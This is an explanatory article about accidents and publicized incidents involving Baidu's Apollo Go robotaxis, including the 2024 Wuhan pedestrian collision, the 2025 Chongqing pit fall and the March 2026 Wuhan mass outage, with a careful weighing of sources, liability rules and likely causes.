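# Accidents and publicized incidents involving Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis

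## How Apollo Go operates and how its incidents become public

Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of Baidu, the Beijing company best known for its search engine. Passengers hail a car through an app, and software drives it, usually with nobody behind the wheel. In China the service is called Luobo Kuaipao, "Carrot Run". It is the country's largest robotaxi operator, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026), and its rivals include Pony.ai and WeRide.

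### From launch to 30 cities

Baidu launched Apollo Go in August 2021. By that December, its chief executive, Robin Li, was reporting 115,000 rides in a quarter, according to DoNews' *萝卜快跑*, a running list of the site's headlines about Apollo Go. Driverless commercial rides began in August 2022 in Wuhan, a central Chinese city of 14 million people, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) from the business site 虎嗅网. Beijing allowed driverless cars in March 2023, and in February 2024 the Wuhan cars began crossing the Yangtze.

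Wuhan became Apollo Go's largest site partly because of "a more relaxed regulatory approach" than other cities took, according to an August 2024 Bloomberg report that Fortune ran as *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024). The report said the city also appealed as a difficult test because rivers divide it into three parts connected by bridges, and local drivers are known for ignoring traffic rules. These conditions also make Wuhan an awkward place for a car to stop without warning.

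Baidu does not publish the size of its fleet, so the Wuhan numbers come from the press and are rough. The Associated Press put the fleet at 300 cars in July 2024 (ABC News, *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China*). On 1 August Bloomberg put it at more than 500, with another 1,000 due by the end of the year. Growth over a few weeks may not explain the whole difference, since the two agencies may have used counts from different dates. A figure of over 1,000 cars as of late 2024 appears in a digest, labelled as AI-generated, attached to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). It fits the expansion plan that Bloomberg described, but is reliable only as an order of magnitude. The cars did not cover all of Wuhan. In May 2024 Baidu gave the service area as about 3,000 square kilometres, and Bloomberg's reporters found that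 the app restricted rides in at least two parts of the city.

Baidu (2026) reported in August, with its second-quarter results, that Apollo Go had reached 28 cities and driven over 350 million kilometres, more than 240 million of them fully driverless. By 16 November, when Baidu released its third-quarter results, the company's count had risen to 30 cities. Its figure for total distance had passed 390 million kilometres by the end of October, including about 34 million driven in the third quarter. Both 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, and Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026) give these numbers, but neither gives a new driverless total.

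Up to 110 million of the 350 million kilometres in the August report fall outside the driverless count, so the total is the wrong basis for calculating how often driverless cars have incidents. Not all 30 cities have a taxi service. According to 虎嗅网, London is still at the stage of road tests and Hong Kong at driverless testing on its airport island, while Dubai has paying passengers in cars without drivers. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), a commentary on the service's absence from Wuhan, reports that Apollo Go completed 3.2 million rides in the first quarter of 2026, but the robotaxi section of Baidu's second-quarter release gives no ride count. Wuhan has not had its full service back since the Wuhan outage, when about 100 cars stopped simultaneously on 31 March 2026.

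### A trip without a driver

Apollo Go's driverless service is Level 4 on the driving automation scale set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could). A Level 4 car drives itself within set areas and conditions and must reach a safe state without human help if something goes wrong. At Level 3, a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over.

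Passengers run into the service's limits on area and conditions. 王 describes a user whose app showed that a car would arrive within a minute. None came, and customer service explained that the service was closed citywide that day because of the weather.

The passenger chooses where to get in and out, and the backend (Baidu's central computers and staff, linked to the cars by a mobile network) finds a car. When Bloomberg's reporters tried the service in July 2024, they sat behind a transparent divider, and the steering wheel turned with nobody in the driver's seat. The car mostly travelled at about 20 kilometres an hour and reached a top speed of 50.

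Once under way, the car has to make moment-to-moment decisions itself, because they cannot wait for a message to travel to a control centre and back. Software uses data from the car's sensors, which include cameras and lidar (a device that measures distance with laser light), to identify surrounding objects and work out their distance and movement. It then chooses a path and a speed. Bloomberg saw one of the Wuhan cars brake hard when a couple on a motorcycle swerved in front of it.

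The backend assigns rides, connects passengers to customer service and provides remote assistance, in which staff at a distance help a car that cannot resolve a situation alone. Baidu can also change where the fleet travels, which an Apollo Go spokesperson told Bloomberg it does in response to demand and other factors. Remote assistance leaves the driving to the car. For example, if a lorry is unloading across the lane and the only way round is over a solid line, the car waits and sends its view of the scene to a remote worker. Once the worker confirms that it may go round, the car does the steering and braking itself. In remote driving, a distant person controls the wheel and pedals, so a dropped connection leaves the car with no driver.

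Chinese regulators are writing that distinction into a mandatory national standard, whose final draft was ready in June 2026. According to 王, the draft permits remote assistance but bars the automated driving system from relying on it to drive. If the connection becomes unstable or the remote help fails, the car must handle the situation with its onboard systems.

It is less clear how much Apollo Go's cars depend on the connection in practice. One clue is a risk notice that passengers accept when they order a ride. Apollo Go updated the notice in August 2026, and it lists network faults, interrupted communications, hacking and power failures as known risks, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a consumer-press article that the finance site republished. Baidu therefore acknowledges that a lost connection can disrupt a trip, but the notice's list of risks does not specify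 what the car will do when that happens.

Passengers cannot take over the driving, but they have a screen, an SOS button, a telephone line and the doors. The clearest description of how these work together comes from a passenger caught in the Wuhan outage, whose account 金融科技日报 repeats from another Chinese outlet. The screen displayed a message telling the passenger to stay inside with the seat belt fastened, because the driving system had a fault and staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the SOS button in the roof, and a customer-service agent answered in about 15 seconds. The agent asked about the trip, blamed a network fault, offered a refund and said the passenger could get out. The door-opening button worked normally. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent could move the car.

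The system cut off another passenger's repeated SOS calls that night, and the passenger had to call the official phone line more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to the news portal 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The SOS button and the phone line both depend on staff being free to answer, and a fault that hits many cars at once fills the queue. Passengers can open the door without staff help, but on a fast road this exposes them to moving traffic. Cars that returned to service in other cities in mid-2026 carry a card showing where to find an emergency pull ring and a hammer for breaking the window, 王 reports.

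### Pulling over or stopping in the lane

When a Level 4 car cannot continue normally, it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which is meant to bring it to a stable stop as safely as circumstances allow. Chinese reports often call this the "minimal-risk strategy". The trigger might be a failed sensor, a lost connection, or conditions the car was not designed for, depending on the company's rules.

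The car can make that stop by pulling over or by stopping in its lane. To pull over, it needs working sensors and enough time to find a free stretch of kerb or hard shoulder, change lanes through traffic and fit into the gap. Stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes and rough detection of what is ahead, so it makes sense as a last resort when much else has failed. But drivers behind then meet a stationary obstacle where they expect moving traffic, with the passengers still inside it. On a back street at 20 kilometres an hour, this is mostly a nuisance. On an elevated expressway, where passengers have no pavement to step on to, it can be more dangerous than continuing slowly to the next exit.

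"Minimal risk" therefore means the least risk the car can manage with whatever still works, as its designers judged it in advance. They usually make that judgement one car at a time, but a rule that is sensible for each car can still be a poor one for the fleet. If a single outside fault triggers the same rule across a fleet, dozens of individually cautious stops together block main roads. 金融科技日报 counts such a collective standstill as a separate harm to public order, which seems correct.

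According to 王's summary, the draft national standard requires a car to make a safe stop by itself when communications fail, for example by slowing down and pulling over. 王 does not specify whether stopping in a live lane would also comply, which is the most important question for a service like Apollo Go. A car that did so would, strictly speaking, have used its own systems to stop.

### How incidents come to light

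Most of what outsiders know about Apollo Go's incidents began with a video or photograph posted by a passenger or bystander. Local or financial media then ask Baidu about it, and the company replies with a short statement. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried in July 2024 followed this pattern. Pictures circulated online, Baidu gave a statement to Chinese media, the financial outlet Yicai added an expert's opinion, and the Associated Press then combined these for readers abroad.

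Police get involved when somebody is hurt or a road is blocked. Caixin reported that during the Wuhan outage, members of the public called the police first, and the police issued a briefing within hours. News of ordinary service changes also tends to come from the public. In mid-2026, users' posts did more than any announcement to spread the news that the cars were back on the road in Guangdong and later in parts of Wuhan. On 26 August, reporters wrote to Apollo Go to ask about the return to Wuhan, but they had received no answer by the time they published.

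These sources differ in what they can prove. A video can show where a car was, whether it was moving and perhaps what colour the light was, but not what the software detected or why the car stopped. Passengers are good witnesses to what the screen displayed and how long they waited, but one who repeats an agent's remark about a "network fault" is only relaying the company's first explanation. Online material about Baidu also needs its origin checked, because 王 writes that paid posters working for social-media agencies spread false information after the Wuhan outage, and that Baidu went to the police about it.

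Baidu is in the best position to know what caused an incident because it holds the cars' records. It also has the most to lose from the answer, and a brief comment to reporters gives outsiders nothing to check. Police are independent of the company and can often use witnesses and camera footage to determine who broke a traffic rule, but a bulletin issued within hours can hardly explain why a car behaved as it did. In their briefing, Wuhan police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure without specifying the mechanism. Experts consulted by the press can explain how such cars generally work, but without the records they can only offer hypotheses about the cause.

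Car industry analyst Xu Zhipeng, whose comments also appeared in 金融科技日报, has said that investigators of an automated car need to know whether automated driving was switched on, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and whether the system recognised the danger and responded as it should. The answers are mainly in the vehicle's data and system records. Investigators must therefore examine those records to establish a technical cause, or Baidu must release enough of them for others to test its explanation.

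Without that, guesses can be repeated until people take them as fact. In July 2026, 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* stated as fact that the root cause of the outage was a broken connection between the cars and the backend, which made the cars stop where they were. That may well be right, but in September, according to 金融科技日报, Apollo Go had still not disclosed what set off the failure.

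## The Wuhan pedestrian collision of 2024 and the Chongqing pit fall of 2025

An Apollo Go car bumped into a pedestrian at a Wuhan junction on 7 July 2024, and another fell into a construction pit in Chongqing on 6 August 2025. These are the best-known Apollo Go failures that involved only one of its cars each. No serious injuries were reported in either case. The widely shared pictures of both events show only the aftermath.

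### What happened at the Wuhan junction

The collision happened on a Sunday at the intersection of Yingwu Avenue and Guobo Avenue in Wuhan's Hanyang district. That afternoon, a Wuhan internet user posted a video of a pedestrian lying in front of the taxi, with traffic police at the scene. These details come from *"Carrot Run" driverless taxi crashed! Official response* (2024), a translated Chinese news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI.

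Baidu said the next day that the car had started moving on a green light and had slight contact with a pedestrian who was crossing on red. The company said it had worked with the police and accompanied the pedestrian to the hospital, where an examination found no obvious external injuries. The pedestrian stayed there for observation.

Accounts of the seconds before the contact differ. According to Baidu's statement, printed in Chinese by the Zhejiang newspaper Qianjiang Evening News (2024), the car was starting up as the light turned green when it touched the pedestrian. Liu (2024), in *Baidu RoboTaxi Bumps Into Jaywalker*, reports that a Baidu representative told Yicai the pedestrian had suddenly run across the road. Hope (2024), in *Self-Driving Taxi Runs Into Jaywalker*, describes the pedestrian as "still crossing the road" when the lights had already changed. Hope was also relaying what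 Baidu had told local media, so this may be only a loose paraphrase. The difference matters because a person who runs out is much harder for a car to avoid than one who has not finished crossing.

Nearly every account relies on Baidu for the colour of the light. The Associated Press report on ABC News said the person was "reportedly" crossing against the light, and none of these outlets quoted the police about it. One possible exception is *Can Laws Keep Pace with Autonomous Vehicles?* (Luo and Chen, 2024), which says a video shows the car proceeding through a green light when it touched the pedestrian. That would independently support Baidu's account. However, the other descriptions of the footage begin with the pedestrian already on the ground, so Luo and Chen either saw a different clip or relied on Baidu's account to interpret the footage.

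News coverage soon dropped the caveat. On 12 July, *Self-driving taxi sparks discussions on challenges, limitations* (Fan, 2024) stated as fact that the pedestrian was crossing against the light. In December 2025, *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou* (Zhang, 2025) referred to "jaywalking pedestrians" in Wuhan, in the plural. Baidu is probably right about the light, since the police were there and could have contradicted its account.

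The accounts of the injury also differ, though less than they seem to. Hope described pictures of the pedestrian sitting upright and apparently unhurt. The AI Incident Database's entry on the collision lists "minor injuries", but its only attached report repeats Baidu's statement about the hospital examination, so the phrase is probably an editor's summary. According to Baidu, the examination found "no obvious external injuries", which rules out visible wounds but not, for example, a concussion. None of these accounts gives the result of the observation.

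### Why commenters sided with Baidu

Shanghai Daily reported that comments on Chinese social media largely supported the company because the pedestrian had broken the law, and both the Associated Press and Hope repeated this. Shanghai Daily gave no count of comments, so its assessment is only a rough guide to opinion. The commenters were also relying on Baidu's account of the traffic light.

An unnamed industry expert told Yicai that self-driving systems are still limited in how they handle unexpected situations, especially when pedestrians, cyclists and drivers break traffic rules. The expert wanted developers to prepare emergency plans for accidents because the technology was not fully mature. Zhang Xiang, a car industry researcher at North China University of Technology, told Fan much the same. Zhang also told the Qianjiang Evening News that operators should adjust where and when their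 cars run, and that the public should show some tolerance towards a new technology.

According to Caixin's *Baidu Robotaxi Accident Shines Spotlight on Safety of Unmanned Cars* (2024), the collision raised doubts about Baidu's claim that self-driving technology will greatly reduce traffic accidents. One minor collision can hardly refute a claim about accident rates. But to prevent most accidents, the technology has to cope with human mistakes, including pedestrians crossing on red.

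### Legal fault under Article 76

A pedestrian who crosses on red does not automatically lose the right to compensation in China. Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, available in English in China Daily's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Road Traffic Safety* (2015), sets out who pays after a crash. The vehicle's compulsory third-party insurance pays first, up to its limit. Liability for any remaining losses depends on who was involved.

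When two motor vehicles collide, each side bears the loss in proportion to its fault. When a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian or a cyclist, the driver pays by default. If there is evidence that the pedestrian was at fault, the driver's share is reduced according to the degree of fault. A driver who was not at fault can still owe up to 10 percent. The driver owes nothing only if the pedestrian ran into the vehicle deliberately.

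If the losses exceed the insurance by 100,000 yuan, a blameless driver would owe at most 10,000 yuan of the excess. A driver who shared the blame with a jaywalker could owe considerably more, but the article gives no formula for the split.

The red light therefore does not settle liability on its own, though some commenters treated it as if it did. If Baidu was right about the light, the pedestrian was at fault, which would reduce the share the car's side owes. But the 10 percent ceiling applies only if the car's side was also free of fault, and a human driver who pulled away on green into somebody in plain view would have trouble showing that.

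Article 76 also assumes there is a driver. According to China Justice Observer's *Road Traffic Safety Law of China (2021)* (2021), the law's last amendment took effect in April 2021. That was more than a year before Apollo Go began driverless commercial rides in Wuhan. Huang Jinjing, who heads the regulation office at the Ministry of Public Security's road safety research centre, told Fan that existing law had not clarified the legal obligations of those involved with automated cars. Ji Xuehong, another researcher at North China University of Technology, pointed to a draft Beijing regulation that would hold the vehicle's owner and manager responsible for an accident when nobody is in the car.

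Under that approach, Baidu would take the driver's place. It is less clear what would count as "fault" in software, or who would judge it. The Wuhan case may never have tested this, because the compulsory insurance could easily have covered a hospital check and some days of observation.

### Whether the car should have stopped

The robotaxi may have been legally in the right and still driven badly. According to Baidu, it was just setting off, so its sensors should have had time to scan the crossing before it moved.

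If the pedestrian was still crossing when the light changed, the car only had to wait, without predicting any unusual behavior. Moving off would then suggest a serious error, such as failing to detect a person close to the bumper or wrongly predicting that the person would clear the lane in time.

If the pedestrian suddenly ran out, whether the car could have stopped in time depends on how long the person was visible. The figures here are assumed. A car accelerating from a standstill at 1.5 metres per second squared reaches about 5 kilometres an hour after one second. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and firm braking, it then needs roughly 65 centimetres and just over half a second to stop. A person running at three metres a second covers a metre in a third of a second. The car could hardly have avoided contact if a vehicle in the next lane hid the runner until the last metre, but it should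 have stopped in time with three metres of clear view.

The Yicai expert's remark about people who break the rules is true in general but explains little about this collision. In Bloomberg's report, a car braked for a swerving motorcycle, so the software can respond to some rule-breakers. To find out why the Wuhan car did not stop in time, an investigator would need its log of when it first detected the pedestrian and what it predicted the person would do next. Footage from a junction camera could confirm the color of the light and the pedestrian's movements.

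### The fall into the Chongqing pit

On 6 August 2025, an Apollo Go car carrying one passenger fell into a pit about three metres deep in Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing in south-western China. No other road user was involved. Apollo Go had operated in Yongchuan since June 2022, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

*Baidu robotaxi falls into construction pit in China, raising safety concerns*, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, draws most of its facts from local newspapers. The passenger, a woman, was uninjured, and residents used a ladder to get her out. Videos showed a white car with a Baidu Apollo logo at the bottom of what looked like a construction trench. The owner of a nearby shop told Huashang Newspaper that the site had barriers and warning signs.

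The Standard gave a similar account. Witnesses said workers had dug up the road for municipal works and fenced it off, and the passenger was reportedly "confused" about how the car had ended up in the hole. The newspaper could not establish whether the car had hit a barrier on the way in.

Menon's *Autonomous Baidu taxi plunges into construction pit, sparks safety debate in China* reports that Reuters confirmed the location shown in the videos but could not determine how the car entered the pit. The location, the car and the fall are therefore well supported. The evidence for barriers is weaker because it comes from people who were nearby. Even if the site had barriers, there may have been an opening in them.

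Menon also wrote that Baidu had yet to comment. The Standard, however, reported a Baidu statement that safety was its "top priority" and that its fleet had driven more than 100 million kilometres in trial operations without a liability accident, meaning one for which the operator is held responsible. Baidu may have issued the statement after Reuters published its report. The statement, as reported, did not mention the barriers or the pit and gave no information about the cause.

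Menon described renewed online debate about whether fully automated cars were ready. The coverage did not report the same support for Baidu as after the Wuhan collision, possibly because commenters had no jaywalker to blame.

### Possible explanations for the fall

The explanations below are hypotheses, and more than one could be true. A full explanation has to cover both what happened at the fence and why the car failed to stop for the hole behind it.

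The car may have failed to recognise the barrier. Thin poles, tape and low plastic fencing return fewer laser points than a wall or another car, and software may dismiss a faint object as noise. A broken barrier and matching marks on the front of the car would support this explanation. The recorded sensor data would show whether the software failed to detect the barrier, or detected it and still planned a path through it.

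The car may have failed to recognise that the road surface was missing. Car-mounted sensors have difficulty detecting holes because the near edge hides most of the hole. A sensor two metres above the road can see only the top 30 centimetres of the far wall of a three-metre-wide pit from 20 metres away. From five metres it can see 1.2 metres of the wall, which is much easier to recognise. Assuming firm braking and a half-second delay, a car can stop in about five and a half metres at 20 kilometres an hour, but needs about 23 metres at 50. The car's speed would therefore show whether it had a realistic chance of stopping once the hole became obvious.

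An outdated map may have contributed to the fall in Chongqing. Robotaxis commonly use detailed maps, and a map made before the digging would show an ordinary lane. Investigators could check whether the car's map predated the work and whether other Apollo Go cars had passed the site safely. An old map could explain why the car took that street, but it would not excuse the fall, because the sensors are meant to detect hazards missing from the map.

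The fence may have had a gap. QipaoBuzz's *Robotaxi Falls into Construction Pit in Chongqing, Passenger Rescued Safely by Ladder*, an anonymous and weakly sourced web page, reports that the car entered the pit moments after a truck left the site. If so, workers might have opened the barrier to let the truck out. Photographs taken before anyone moved the fencing, or footage from a nearby shop, could show whether there was a gap. A gap would make the contractor partly responsible, but the car would still have failed to avoid the pit.

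The Standard described "cloud safety drivers" at Baidu's Yongchuan base who have a steering wheel, pedals and a 360-degree view. They can control cars remotely when the cars run into problems, which is remote driving as well as remote assistance. The newspaper did not report whether anyone was watching or controlling this car. If staff step in only when the car signals a problem, they offer little protection against a hazard the car has not detected. The backend's connection and control logs would show whether a person was involved.

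No official finding on the cause appears to have been published. Zhang's article listed the fall among earlier robotaxi accidents four months later but still gave no explanation.

### Other collisions linked to Baidu

Few other collisions involving Apollo Go are well documented. In 2022 an internet user posted a photograph of a Baidu test car with heavy damage to its left rear. According to the same translated report that gave the location of the Wuhan collision, Baidu said a truck had hit the car from behind during normal driving and that the company had reported the accident to regulators.

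A much more serious crash happened in Zhuzhou, Hunan province, on 6 December 2025, but Apollo Go did not operate the car. It belonged to Hello, a company best known for shared bicycles. *China’s first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the car struck two pedestrians and trapped one underneath, and that both went into intensive care. Industry insiders told Yicai that the crash was probably the first Chinese robotaxi accident to cause serious injury.

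Baidu's connection to the crash is uncertain. The database entry *City of Zhuzhou in Hunan Suspended Hellobike Robotaxi Service After Vehicle Struck Two Pedestrians* (2026) lists the Baidu Apollo RT6, the model Apollo Go uses, among the systems allegedly involved. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) also links the car to Baidu's technology, but gives the wrong year for the crash in one place. Zhou and Lin, in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*, established that the car was not Hello's own HR1 model, which is consistent with Baidu having built the car but does not prove that it did. They also reported that Hello considered buying Baidu's detailed maps but decided against it.

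The crash therefore does not belong in Apollo Go's accident count, though it could reveal a weakness in Baidu's technology if the link is confirmed. Police in Zhuzhou collected evidence from Hello and commissioned technical tests of the car, according to the database entry. If published, the results could show what the car detected before it hit the pedestrians and whose software was controlling it.

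## Cars that stop in traffic, from single stalls to the Wuhan outage of March 2026

Wuhan residents were complaining about Apollo Go cars stopping in traffic nearly two years before the March 2026 outage. On 30 May 2024, DoNews reported Apollo Go's response to a complaint that its cars seriously disrupted traffic. The company said the complaint was badly at odds with the facts and that it had gone to the police. Going to the police does not show that the complaint was false, and many more complaints followed.

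### The stalls of 2024

By 10 July, three days after the pedestrian collision, Wuhan's citizen message board had 324 messages about Apollo Go, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost. Some described cars that sat through green lights, rushed into the middle of junctions on red or froze halfway through turns. Most people were complaining, the Qianjiang Evening News found, though some only wanted more pick-up points. Several people said the cars made rush-hour jams worse, and some wanted the city to ban them at those times.

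The Wuhan Economic Development Zone, a district on the city's outskirts, replied that the car was a test car still undergoing adjustment, and that its traffic police would regularly raise problems with the company. (The English translation in the AI Incident Database describes the car as "involved in the lawsuit", but the Chinese phrase almost certainly refers to a complaint on the board.) In the Qianjiang Evening News's slightly sterner version, the traffic police summon the company's managers from time to time. The "test car" answer is odd because Apollo Go had been selling driverless rides in Wuhan since August 2022.

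A passenger whom the Qianjiang Evening News called Hu Gang said the car hesitated at complicated turns and waited for oncoming vehicles that were still far away, while traffic queued behind it and drivers honked. Otherwise, Hu said, it drove carefully, at about 50 kilometres an hour where the limit was 60.

That kind of caution causes much longer delays in heavy traffic. If oncoming cars arrive at random at a rate of q per second, and a driver will turn only into a gap of at least t seconds, the average wait is (e^(qt) − qt − 1)/q seconds. With ten oncoming cars a minute, a driver who accepts a five-second gap waits about 3 seconds on average, and one who insists on ten seconds waits about 16. With twenty cars a minute, the waits rise to about 8 and 71 seconds, and the second driver may miss the whole green light. The gap lengths are assumed, but the example shows how a car that is only slow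 in light traffic can appear frozen at rush hour.

Caution does not explain why some cars entered junctions on red. Some may have been moving into the marked waiting areas that many Chinese junctions provide for left-turning traffic, which can look like running the light. Others may have made mistakes, and the messages alone are not enough to tell which cars did.

Residents nicknamed the cars "silly radishes", a pun on the service's Chinese name, Fortune reported that August. Ji Xuehong, the researcher who commented on liability after the pedestrian collision, expected robotaxis to respond slowly at peak hours and in complicated traffic, and asked the public for more tolerance. Such a stall involves one car and usually ends when a gap appears or remote staff step in.

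### The map fault of August 2024

Cao (2024), in *Baidu Maps reports brief service outage amid autonomous driving push*, reported that some of the map service's servers stopped working on the afternoon of 7 August 2024 and that Baidu had fixed them by around 4 p.m. Users lost navigation and ride-hailing functions, and one driver took a wrong turn. Cao also mentioned small disruptions to "smart vehicle operations" that rely on the app. The article did not report that Apollo Go had paused its service or that any robotaxi had stopped, although the outage could be mistaken for an earlier fleet-wide failure.

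*China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* (Smy, 2026) also mentions "a similar stoppage in late 2024" that led to a suspension. This looks like a misreading. According to Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, it was the approval of new permits that stopped in late 2024, after protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs. The Associated Press (AP, 2026) called the Wuhan outage the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in China, and there is no good evidence against that.

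### The evening of 31 March 2026

Police started getting calls about stopped Apollo Go cars at 8:57 p.m., according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). The technology news site TechNode gives 8:57 as the time the cars stopped, but some had probably stopped earlier. A passenger surnamed Zhou boarded at about 8:30 and said the car stopped more than ten minutes later, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Another, surnamed Lu, said at around 10:40 that he had been stuck for nearly two hours. If their estimates are right, the first cars stopped at roughly 8:45.

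Many of them stopped on the Second and Third Ring Roads, which are fast, largely elevated urban roads without traffic lights. Some stood in the fast lane or the middle of the carriageway with their hazard lights flashing. Lu described large trucks speeding past on both sides.

Other vehicles then ran into some of the stationary cars. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, a report for China's Jiemian News, mentions online videos of rear-end collisions. ACS (2026), the Australian Computer Society's news service, reproduces a journalist's post of one such crash. Smy, citing the trade publication Automotive World, reported at least three accidents. Police said nobody was injured. That is consistent with the crashes, since a low-speed or glancing collision can leave everyone unhurt, but luck also played a part.

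By the early hours of 1 April, police and Apollo Go staff had gone from car to car to get the last passengers out and had towed the cars away, TechNode reported.

About 100 is a fair estimate of how many cars stopped in the Wuhan outage, but the number is uncertain and does not come from Baidu's records. The best source is a traffic officer who said in a video published by the Shanghai outlet The Paper that at least 100 cars were affected (Li and Woo, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, Reuters). AP attributes "more than 100" to the police statement, but the wording that ACS quotes refers only to "multiple" cars. Internet Info Agency (2026) gives a figure of up to 100, and 凤凰网's July commentary gives 80 to 100 without naming a source. ACS's figure of "hundreds" is an outlier.

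Accounts of the doors also conflict. Spooky wrote that some people "simply couldn't open the car doors". The traffic officer said that the doors could be opened but that some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. Lu told Wang the same about his own car, and the passenger whose SOS call got through opened the door and left. Spooky identified no passenger whose door failed, and the claim appeared nine days later on a site devoted to curiosities. It may have begun with people who felt unable to leave. Zhou's car, for instance, repeatedly warned her not to open the door.

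### How Baidu handled the passengers

How quickly passengers got an answer varied widely. One SOS call connected in about 15 seconds, but Lu filmed the system repeatedly disconnecting his calls. He eventually got through on the company's telephone hotline, where an agent promised to send a specialist. Nearly an hour later nobody had come, so Lu called the police, who arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 p.m. Zhou waited an hour and a half for a specialist who never came, until passing traffic police rescued her.

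Agents also gave passengers different advice, telling one to get out and another to stay in the car. Neither instruction was obviously wrong on a fast road, but these passengers needed somebody to stop the traffic or move the car. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* describes a man who made more than a dozen calls in half an hour before he reached an agent, who asked him to remain in the car. After an hour there, he called the police, who found somebody to drive it to a safe place.

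The app did not help. Lu's app still showed the trip as under way. ACS quoted a post on the social network Rednote by another passenger, whose order was cancelled after 10:30 p.m. while they were still stuck on an overpass among dump trucks.

Apollo Go offered Lu a free ride, another free trip and two vouchers worth 20 yuan (about three US dollars) each. Lu told Wang that this did not make up for the lost time and the distress. The company charged Zhou the full fare, and she said its customer service did not mention compensation. An agent had offered a refund to the passenger who got out early. Because the three outcomes differed, it seems likely that individual agents were deciding for themselves that night.

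Customer-service staff may not have known much more than the passengers did. One representative told City News Service that they knew of no widespread fault and could look into a case only if given the vehicle's number. Customer service told Jiemian News that operations in Wuhan had resumed, but on 1 April it also confirmed that the service was suspended across the city.

### What probably stopped the cars

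Baidu has not published a cause, and the police's phrase "system failure" does not specify what failed. Gizmodo's *What Happens When Your Robotaxi Glitches?* (2026) credits the phrase to Baidu, but it came from the police. Customer-service agents blamed the network, and Lu heard the same explanation in an automated voice message in the car after about half an hour. EVMagz reported a similar explanation from customer service, "network abnormalities".

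Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the backend was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at once. Each car runs its own copy of the software on its own computers, so a hundred unrelated faults in one evening would be extremely unlikely, but all the cars share the backend. According to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026), robotaxi companies run routing, navigation and remote assistance for the whole fleet on a central cloud, so one serious fault there can disable many cars.

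If Zhu is right, the outage probably unfolded as follows. The cars lost their link to the backend, or the backend stopped responding, which a car's software cannot distinguish from a lost link. Remote staff could then no longer see the cars or help them. After some time without a response, each car's software determined that it could not continue normally and began a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in this case a stop in its lane. Dozens of cars did this within a short time, their passengers all called for help at once, and staff had to reach them through the resulting traffic jams.

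Only parts of this explanation have a named source. Zhu inferred that the link had broken and said that such a break hinders remote monitoring and intervention. According to 金融科技日报, unnamed insiders told The Paper that an unexpected situation had probably triggered a safety self-check. Analysts cited by TechNode also suspected a "safe stop" mechanism, but thought a problem with cloud communication or a flaw in the algorithms might have triggered it. Nobody with access to the cars' records has publicly confirmed any of these accounts.

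The passengers' accounts mostly fit the sequence, but Zhou's car kept reporting a problem before it stopped, and the passenger who got out early said the ride was jerky from the start, although the car kept to the right route. This seems more like an intermittent failure of a connection or service than a sudden, complete one. Passengers could still telephone and post online, so a collapse of Wuhan's whole mobile network is unlikely. The fault was more probably in Baidu's servers or in the cars' own connection to them. Somebody could drive one stopped car away, so at least that car's motor, steering and brakes were working.

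Accounts of Lu's rescue differ. Wang reports that Lu said the car pulled off the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded, which suggests that it could move again once somebody was on the line. City News Service reports that police and an Apollo Go driver got him off the road. Both accounts could be partly true, but confirming who or what was steering would require the car's log.

It is also unclear why only about a tenth of the Wuhan fleet, which Tech Brew put at over 1,000 cars, is known to have stopped. Many of the others may have been parked or charging on a Tuesday night, or may have stopped on side streets where nobody called the police. The fault may also have hit only part of the backend. A software error is also possible, because cars with identical software can fail together if they receive the same bad update or instruction. Zhu's explanation is still the most likely,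 but the simultaneous stops point to a shared cause, which could be something other than a broken link.

### Whether stopping was the safe response

The insiders who spoke to The Paper defended the cars' behaviour, saying that the system stopped the cars deliberately for safety and that similar events have happened abroad. That would be a fair defence if the fault had left the cars unable to sense their surroundings and with no better option.

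But the most likely explanation of the outage, that only the link to the backend failed, undermines that defence. The cars would still have had their cameras, lidar and driving software, and could have used them to reach a safer place. Zhu objected that affected cars should ideally pull over to the roadside rather than stop in active lanes. Tech Brew noted that robotaxis are generally designed to pull over, and that nobody had explained why these did not.

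A stationary car on a fast road is dangerous because other traffic can hide it until a driver is too close to stop. If a driver is following a lorry at 80 kilometres an hour and the lorry swerves around a stopped robotaxi, the driver may first see the robotaxi from 40 metres away. The driver needs about a second and a half to react and covers 33 metres in that time. Firm braking takes another 41 metres, so the driver hits the robotaxi unless the next lane is free. Hazard lights do little to help because the lorry blocks the driver's view of them until it swerves.

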